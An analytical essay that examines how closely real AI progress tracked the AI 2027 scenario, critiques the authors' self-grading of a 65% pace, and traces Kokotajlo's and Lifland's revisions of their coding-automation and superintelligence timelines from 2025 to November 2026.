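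The choice of starting date adds a few more months. The story's Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. Dividing 23 by 0.65 gives March 2028, three months later than the authors' method. In August, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a pace of 75% would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% in early 2028. Those results fit a starting date of January 2027 rather than March. The Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone, so the story may well reach it before March, but AI 2027 doesn't give a date for it.

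### The adjustment for slower growth

AI Futures Project adjusts the result of the simple division because it expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years. That would slow the progress made without AI's help. The adjustment moves its estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The calculation uses the AI Futures Model, the authors' simulation of AI progress. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The authors first turned off the expected slowdown in chips and staff and set the model's parameters so that the takeoff happened on the dates from the simple division. Then they turned the slowdown back on without changing anything else and read off the new dates.

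The start moved by about half a year and the end by about a year, so the takeoff now lasts two years, twice as long as in the story. This makes sense if the slowdown gets worse over time. The 65% comes from a year in which OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold. A takeoff in 2029 would come after several more years of growth, and a company that keeps multiplying its chips at that rate will eventually run short of money or electricity.

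The adjusted dates may be too late because the model includes AI that speeds up research on algorithms, but not AI that helps design and produce better chips. AI Futures Project acknowledges that including this second kind of feedback would shorten the takeoff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't adopt the adjusted dates as their forecasts either. At the time, Kokotajlo expected coding automation later than mid-2028 but a faster takeoff after it, and Lifland expected it later still. By August, Kokotajlo had used the 75% figure to move his model's date for the Automated Coder forward by only one month. The grading has influenced their forecasts much less than it has influenced public discussion of them.

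### Why the pace may not stay constant

In the roughly nine months from publication to the end of 2025, progress at 65% speed covered just under six months of the story. That put it at the story's late September, three months behind schedule. If progress matched the story's pace from then on, the takeoff would start in April 2027. The authors' date of December 2027 is eight months later because they assume that progress continues at 65% speed, so most of the delay they predict was still to come at the end of 2025.

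That assumption is reasonable for steady progress, such as on a building project, but AI 2027 describes progress that accelerates because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Two processes of this kind can look almost identical early on and still finish years apart.

In the faster version of the time-horizon forecast, for example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes unlimited after 45 months. If each doubling instead takes only 5% less time, the first two take 8.8 months rather than 8.6, and a grader at that point would report a pace of 0.97. But the horizon becomes unlimited after 90 months, which is half the predicted pace. The grader could learn almost nothing from the early results about how quickly the doubling times shrink, which determines the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter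 post from November 2026, Zvi makes the general point that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can lead to dramatic differences in when things happen.

The error could also go the other way, because a delay in 2025 needn't carry over into 2027 if uplift catches up with the story. The AI 2027 team's later estimates suggest that something like this may have happened. They put the average pace at 0.65 up to the end of 2025 and 0.75 up to July 2026, which implies a pace of about 0.9 in the months between.

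This comparison is only suggestive because the measures changed between February and August. The August evaluation dropped the old benchmark and compute predictions and estimated uplift separately for public models and models inside companies. In the reconstruction, removing benchmarks and compute from the February score lowers it from 65% to 61%, so dropping those two categories probably didn't cause the rise by itself. The August evaluation also added new failures. Its worst result was for public salience, meaning how much the public thinks about AI, because the chosen survey showed no increase. The evaluators still think AI has become more salient and that they may have picked the wrong survey.

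Uplift changed far more. The February grading put it at the story's level for mid-May 2025, and in November Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the story. By these estimates, uplift advanced by almost 23 months of the story in about ten months, more than twice the story's speed. Whether that jump is real or partly a measurement error, the 2025 pace predicted uplift in 2026 poorly.

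### The authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a reputational stake in the grades, and they had to make many judgement calls, including which company to compare with OpenBrain and how much AI was speeding up research. Readers have to trust them on some of these values, especially the speedup.

Their quantitative choices don't look self-serving. They could have removed their worst score by measuring uplift from their revised starting value, but they kept the original. Their cutoff date also excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, though they doubted including them would have changed much.

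The prose was graded more leniently, and its grades don't fit the numbers very well. One reader pointed out that on AI 2027's April 2025 graph, Agent-1 seemed to have an 80% time horizon of between one working week and one working month. No model was near that at the end of 2025, so the reader asked how the descriptions of Agent-1 could be mostly correct. The descriptions are probably loose enough to fit much weaker models, so leaving the prose out of the 65% was the right decision.

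The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, also grades its own predictions, but with a stricter method. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition gives a verdict and a justification for each. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

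AI 2027 would do worse under that system. Of its eight graded values outside compute, only revenue and one of the two time-horizon scores were on time or early. OSWorld missed its deadline by about a month and would count as a miss, whereas a pace multiplier gives it 0.73. A pace is more informative for a scenario, because a reader who wants to know when the takeoff will come needs to know how late each prediction was. But it gives near misses fairly good scores, and a deadline only five months away is hard to miss by much.

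Other people's overall impressions were close to the authors' result of 65%. One reader had felt that reality was a little slower than the scenario and was surprised by the 65%. Another, who had assessed the scenario the previous November, would have guessed 75–80%. A third posted ChatGPT's estimate of 70%, with a range of 60–80%, as of mid-March 2026. These are weak checks, since all three readers had already seen the authors' number and ChatGPT explicitly started from it.

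### Newman's objection to the average

Steve Newman argued that the 65% mostly reflects things that aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and datacenter construction. He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, and it had the lowest score.

The reconstruction partly supports Newman. The measures he considers remote from the real world (benchmarks, time horizons and compute) average 0.75 and raise the overall score, while uplift and the money category average 0.49.

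However, the low figure for the other two depends on valuation, which reflects investors' expectations and borrowing costs as well as AI's usefulness. Using revenue alone for the money category gives 1.16, and averaging that with uplift gives 0.67, almost the same as the overall score. This agreement isn't reassuring, because revenue ran ahead of schedule while uplift ran at about a sixth of the predicted pace, so no single pace describes both.

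Benchmark results can also overstate how useful an agent's work is. ChatGPT's comment on the grading cites a METR finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon fell from about 50 minutes under automatic grading to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. AI 2027 forecast the benchmark scores themselves, so this gap lowers the pace only if it is growing or is wider than AI 2027 expected. The gap matters more for the date, because the takeoff depends on agents whose work a company can use.

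Kokotajlo replied that revenue is closely tied to real capabilities and has since overtaken the forecast. This answers the claim that nothing in the score reflects the real world, but not the point about uplift. A company can earn more than expected from customers without its own research speeding up, and in the story, faster research causes the takeoff.

Newman's objection therefore applies more strongly to the date than to the pace. The 65% figure is a fair summary of how the predictions did, but using it as the speed of the whole scenario requires assuming that chips, benchmark scores, revenue and research will all fall behind by similar proportions, which they didn't in 2025.

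### Nine months is a short test

The grading covers only about nine months of a 33-month story, so misdating a level by one month changes its pace by about 0.11. If every level were misdated by a month in the same direction, the overall pace would be 0.54 or 0.76 instead of 0.65, and the takeoff would start in June 2028 or July 2027, a shift of five to seven months. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but some errors here have common causes, such as the choice to measure OpenAI.

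More time helps with this problem, but not with the question of whether a takeoff will happen at all. Newman has argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower, more complicated change make similar predictions for the period before AI reaches roughly human level in all areas. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could separate the two views before then. He expects some evidence earlier, though it will need careful interpretation, and Newman agreed that he had overstated the point. In February, AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

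### Two outside comparisons

*AI 2027 Tracker* is more independent than the AI 2027 team's own grading, but not fully independent. Its author works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection with the AI 2027 team. Every week, AI agents gather evidence on the 53 predictions and draft updates, and the author approves every change of status. Each prediction has its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and what would change its status, so the grading is easier to challenge than a single average.

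The tracker rated 51% of predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, which its author considers broadly in line with the 65% pace. But a share of predictions can't be compared directly with a speed. If every prediction came true at exactly 65% of the predicted speed, a strict grader would mark them all late, and a lenient one might mark them all on track.

The tracker also uses AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points, so agreement between the two is only weak confirmation. The tracker's author has a stake in the result too, because they started it after friends dismissed the scenario and hope it will create a sense of urgency about AI safety.

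Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions by several other groups of forecasters with about 18 months of results. He finds that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

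Todd also reports his own mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress was roughly four times as fast as he had forecast, a much larger error than AI 2027's. He thinks he went wrong partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

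Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts because progress has run at 70–90% of the speed it predicted. That range is the authors' own estimate from August, so his ranking isn't independent evidence of the pace. He also notes that even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

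Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged most of the median benchmark forecasts in the AI 2025 survey to be pretty good. Those respondents followed AI closely and were predicting only a year ahead. AI 2027's predictions therefore look much more impressive next to those of superforecasters and the public than next to those of other people who followed AI closely.

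The ranking also depends on which questions each forecaster answered. Todd's largest mistake was on FrontierMath, which AI 2027 made no prediction about. Both predicted the 80% time horizon, and there Todd seems to have done better. He forecast about six hours by the end of 2026 and considered that on track in October. The central run of AI 2027's model reaches 120 hours by then, more than four doublings beyond Todd's figure. Even at one doubling every three months, the fastest trend METR has measured, AI would need another year to get from six hours to 120.

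## How the authors revised their timelines

Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. By November 2026, they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, roughly when it does in the story. Over those two years, they replaced their forecasting model, added new kinds of evidence to it and changed the milestone they were forecasting.

The authors replaced the Superhuman Coder, the milestone they used in 2025, with the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers AC slightly easier to reach. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone than either, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The authors use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI),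 which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | — | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | — | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | — |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
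| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

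Most of the dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. Kokotajlo originally gave 2028 as his date for the intelligence explosion, and the project later listed it as his AGI median. Lifland got his first AGI date by adding a year to his date for the Superhuman Coder.

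The forecasts from August 2026 onwards also rest on a different assumption, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary material implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

### Longer timelines in 2025

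Both forecasters had revised their timelines by much more before AI 2027 was published. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November of that year. The 2070 and 2050 figures are reconstructed from his answers to a different question. In 2018, for example, he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. It was 2038 when he started the first draft of the scenario in January 2024, and 2032 by the end of that year.

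Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, two months before publication, when he moved it to 2028. He said his main reason was Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real research. He suspected he found it convincing partly because gains from pre-training had slowed.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He attributed this to METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and to corrections to the timelines model after titotal's critique. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* dropped an argument, based on the difference between companies' public and internal models, for ever-faster growth in time horizons.

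The response defends using a flawed model because people can't avoid decisions that depend on timelines. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AGI arrives before they graduate has to weigh their regret if it does against the benefits of the degree if it comes later. For a decision like this, the chance of a very early date matters more than the median, so moving the median from 2031 to 2033 may make little difference.

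In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate to the end of 2029 after discussing timelines with Ryan Greenblatt. In November he wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". That was about two years later than his median at publication.

### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues published a new model in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). AI 2027 had used separate models for the arrival of the Superhuman Coder and the takeoff that follows. The new model covers both in three stages.

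In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. It ties the trend to effective compute, so the horizon grows more slowly if companies run short of chips or researchers. Before then, AI also automates some of the coding, which speeds up research a little, so the next level of ability arrives sooner.

In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. A company with an Automated Coder still needs people to decide what is worth coding. When AI also matches the best of those people at this, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher.

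The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. By then AI does the research. Better AI researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty, each step takes less time than the one before and progress explodes. If the added difficulty is greater, progress gradually slows even though no human is holding it back.

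The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project attributes a significant part of that shift to lower expectations of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. Those expectations fell mainly because of a decision about how to model research, although METR's trial also suggested a smaller speedup.

Lifland's AGI median moved by three and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and at most two of those years came from outside events in 2025. He moved it two years in July because of the corrections and METR's trial, which was the only outside event on his list. The rest of the change followed from early results of the new model. Kokotajlo had already made about two years of his two-and-a-half-year change by November, and the slower pace of real progress seems to have mattered more to him.

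In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the model's results, putting his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later and his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. These adjustments shortened the time between the two milestones by three years. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI that helps to design chips and AI that automates the wider economy.

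### Had the authors moved the date?

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors had postponed their prediction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of The Guardian's story, reports that they had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. It quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, who said many others had also moved their dates later over the previous year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. He expected real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society.

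According to the same article, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had called the scenario a work of fiction. His objection is to much more than the dates, so moving the story to 2031 would give someone who agrees with him no more reason to believe it.

AI Futures Project published its clarification on 27 January and listed three errors in the coverage. It said some articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode, 2027, with a new date that wasn't a mode, and several treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's forecast, although the website used Lifland's parameters by default.

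The third complaint is the easiest to check. In January, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, so "early 2030s" was wrong for him. The website's date came from a single run of the model with every parameter set to its median value, so it wasn't Lifland's median either. A forecast median comes from many runs with randomly drawn values, and the two dates can differ a lot. The single run reached superintelligence in July 2034, but Lifland's adjustments imply that the many runs had a median of about mid-2036 for TED-AI, an earlier milestone.

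The complaint about confidence looks weaker, at least for The Guardian. Antena 3 mentions in its version that 2027 was only the authors' "most likely" date and that some of them expected a later one.

In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 reported a delay of about four years, from 2027 to May 2031. This figure compares a mode with the output of a single run, but it falls within the range of three to five years that AI Futures Project gave for the change in its model. The article attributes the delay to limits on electricity, datacenter construction and chips, while AI Futures Project emphasised slower gains from AI-assisted research.

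Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their dates, but they exaggerated the change, mainly in Kokotajlo's case. AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or new mode. The year in the scenario's title probably contributed to the misunderstanding too.

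Lifland told AXRP that the overall date was close to the modal year for basically everyone on the team, and that they didn't simply list the most likely event at each point, because the result would have contained too few surprises. Even so, 2027's status as the most likely year deserves some caution, because anyone who builds a date out of plausible next steps is likely to place it too early. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. A writer who always picks the more likely length gets a story that lasts 20 months. But the most likely number of slow steps is four, which gives 36 months.

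### April 2026: faster coding agents

The authors shortened their timelines only nine weeks after the clarification. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons:

- METR had released a new set of tasks, on which time horizons grew faster.
- The model now included Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
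- They shortened their estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

By a rough calculation, the faster trend accounts for most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. Going from two hours to a working year takes about ten doublings, so cutting each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three working years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The total of 21 months slightly exceeds the actual change of about 18, probably because doublings get shorter over time in the model, which leaves less time to save. Lifland's median moved about as far without the lower requirement, so the faster trend must have been the main cause for him too.

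METR's change of tasks and the models of early 2026 both contributed to that faster trend, and the published explanation doesn't separate their effects.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought the change outside the benchmarks might be even larger. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year. At the 65% pace found in the grading, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028, close to Kokotajlo's new date.

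They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would be automated even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at these companies believed in an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers' belief in it must count slightly in its favour. But they noted that many other researchers expect it later, and that companies may attract people who already believe in short timelines.

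### August 2026: uplift and revenue

By August, the authors wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon is enough. They added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, coding uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the added speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

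months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x uplift in August 2026, a 20x uplift when the Automated Coder arrives, and a five-month doubling time for the added speed (the uplift minus 1). The added speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His final median was six months earlier, partly because doublings in the full model get shorter as AI approaches full automation.

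The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The range from METR's newer trial starts at 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound. Using that figure in the formula delays the Automated Coder until spring 2030. The average answer in Anthropic's staff survey in April was 4x. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from the same surveys, the formula gives early 2027.

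The revenue method starts from the finding that the leading company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The authors extended this relationship and guessed how much a company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected growth to slow, so their median assumption for current growth was five to seven times a year. As with time horizons, forecasters still have to choose the level at which coding counts as automated.

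Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and he was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement made him slightly more confident, but it isn't very strong support because he chose all the inputs and already had a view about the date. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

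Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, published his own forecast for the first time. The table below gives each forecaster's dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

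The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by decades on the latest. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the 70% chance it gave him of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, because doing so had worked before. In April 2025 he had predicted 2030 for the Superhuman Coder when the old model's estimate was December 2028, and by August 2026 he thought his date looked better than the model's. He also worried that a shortage of good training data could slow progress.

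Some of the August changes affected the takeoff forecast. The authors had previously assumed that a new algorithm improves AI immediately. They now included the time needed to train a model that uses it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But new evidence on research taste suggested a faster takeoff. In preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, and Halstead took the result as a sign that human-level coding might also be closer than he had thought.

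### November 2026: back to 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. After 19 months of revisions, the authors were back at about the scenario's date of August 2027.

They revised their timelines mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of this speedup in Kokotajlo's version of the model had been less than 4%.

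They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
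| Tom Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Its two dates differ only in whether the authors allow for uncertainty about the inputs. The method is conservative in one way, because more capable AI should speed up research further. But it would give too early a date if the short period of fast progress it extrapolates from turned out to be a temporary jump.

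The labour uplift method gives the latest date. The authors think its assumption of steady exponential growth may be too cautious, since it leaves out the effects of further automation. They also think staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. These errors would push the date in opposite directions, so the method could be about right even if both are large.

Each extra point on the capability index seems to add more uplift than the last, and in the fourth method the authors extend that trend. If staff reports are accurate, this gives a date of December 2027. If AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, uplift has risen more steeply and the date is July 2027.

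Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep AI research accelerating without matching growth in chips. That condition is one of the main points in dispute, so the result can't help settle it.

These methods are not fully independent, because most of them depend on evidence about Anthropic. Three rely at least partly on how Anthropic's staff describe their own work or how Anthropic rates its automation, and others rely on METR's measurement of the company. If Anthropic's situation is unusual, or if METR misjudged the cause of the company's faster progress, most of the dates would shift together.

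For the last method, the authors ran their full model many times with different inputs, kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and looked at when those runs produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median date was February 2027, only three months later. In these runs, AI's research taste typically matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs were growing more slowly than usual.

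February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The filter keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model and assumes their inputs are correct. But a result with a prior chance below 4% is also a reason to suspect that the model's structure is wrong, and if it is, these runs may not predict what comes next. The calculation also treats 1.7x as exact, although METR allowed for a wide range.

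Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and a wrong structure as explanations for their model's failure, but they described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. In December 2025, the model's forecast for full coding automation had moved later, largely because they expected less speed-up before that point. If METR is right, they underestimated that speed-up, which may be one reason the model failed.

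The authors' overall forecasts were less extreme than the filtered model's, but they still changed a lot. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, he had given only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by June 2027. When he allowed for unknown mistakes, he had assumed they would make the model's forecasts too fast, but the large mistake discovered in November had made them too slow.

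The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the forecaster. This also implies that AI able to take over AI research will soon outdo experts in every other field. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 35% chance to TED-AI by the end of that year thinks that if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, TED-AI will probably follow within months.

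Kokotajlo wrote that he was scared, sad and angry. The authors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on course to make such a system's goals match what people want. Their forecast applies only if no such slowdown happens, so if one did, nobody could tell whether 2027 would have been right.

### Reactions to the November forecast

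The one-line summary of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, also wrongly states that the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved forward by five months. The article itself explains that five months is how far real AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by at least a year and Lifland's by about three years.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) sets the forecast beside other recent warnings. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls fears about the following May an outlier and reports that most people, even in the AI safety community, still expect such extreme risks to be a few years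 away. It also notes that the community is small, so several alarming statements in the same month may be reactions to one METR report and to each other.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

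Mowshowitz also criticised how suddenly people had changed their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he asked why anyone needed METR staff to confirm it. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that moved by about three years in less than three months. But waiting for an outside check was reasonable, because the companies had an interest in appearing to progress quickly and METR's first trial had shown that people's impressions of a speed-up can be very unreliable.

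Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises the more fundamental objection that METR's study covers only AI research. He had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect progress elsewhere to wait for things such as data from other fields. He argues that METR's results give them no reason to change that expectation.

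This objection weakens the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI more than the one for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Tadepalli's second objection applies to both. He thinks growth in the computing power available for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, METR attributed to AI some acceleration that came from more computing power, and the feedback loop in which AI improves AI is weaker than the authors assumed.

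Summaries of METR's study can obscure this possibility. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation. Tadepalli reads the finding more narrowly, as applying to the compute used to train models. Experiments also use chips, so a company with more chips can test more ideas even if its AI is no better at research. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge how well METR's 80% estimate allows for this.

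Naam's objection to time horizons, published ten days after the forecast, also applies to the authors' recent updates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasters had to work from theory when they lacked real data, but should now rely on what companies report about agents at work. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, which makes AI look more useful than it is in messier jobs.

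Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict the November forecast, because it comes from OpenAI and Google, whereas the authors relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic. Agents could be unreliable at those two companies while Anthropic gets much more out of its own. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without people to catch its mistakes, so the low success rates Naam reports would have to rise very quickly for one to arrive in 2027.
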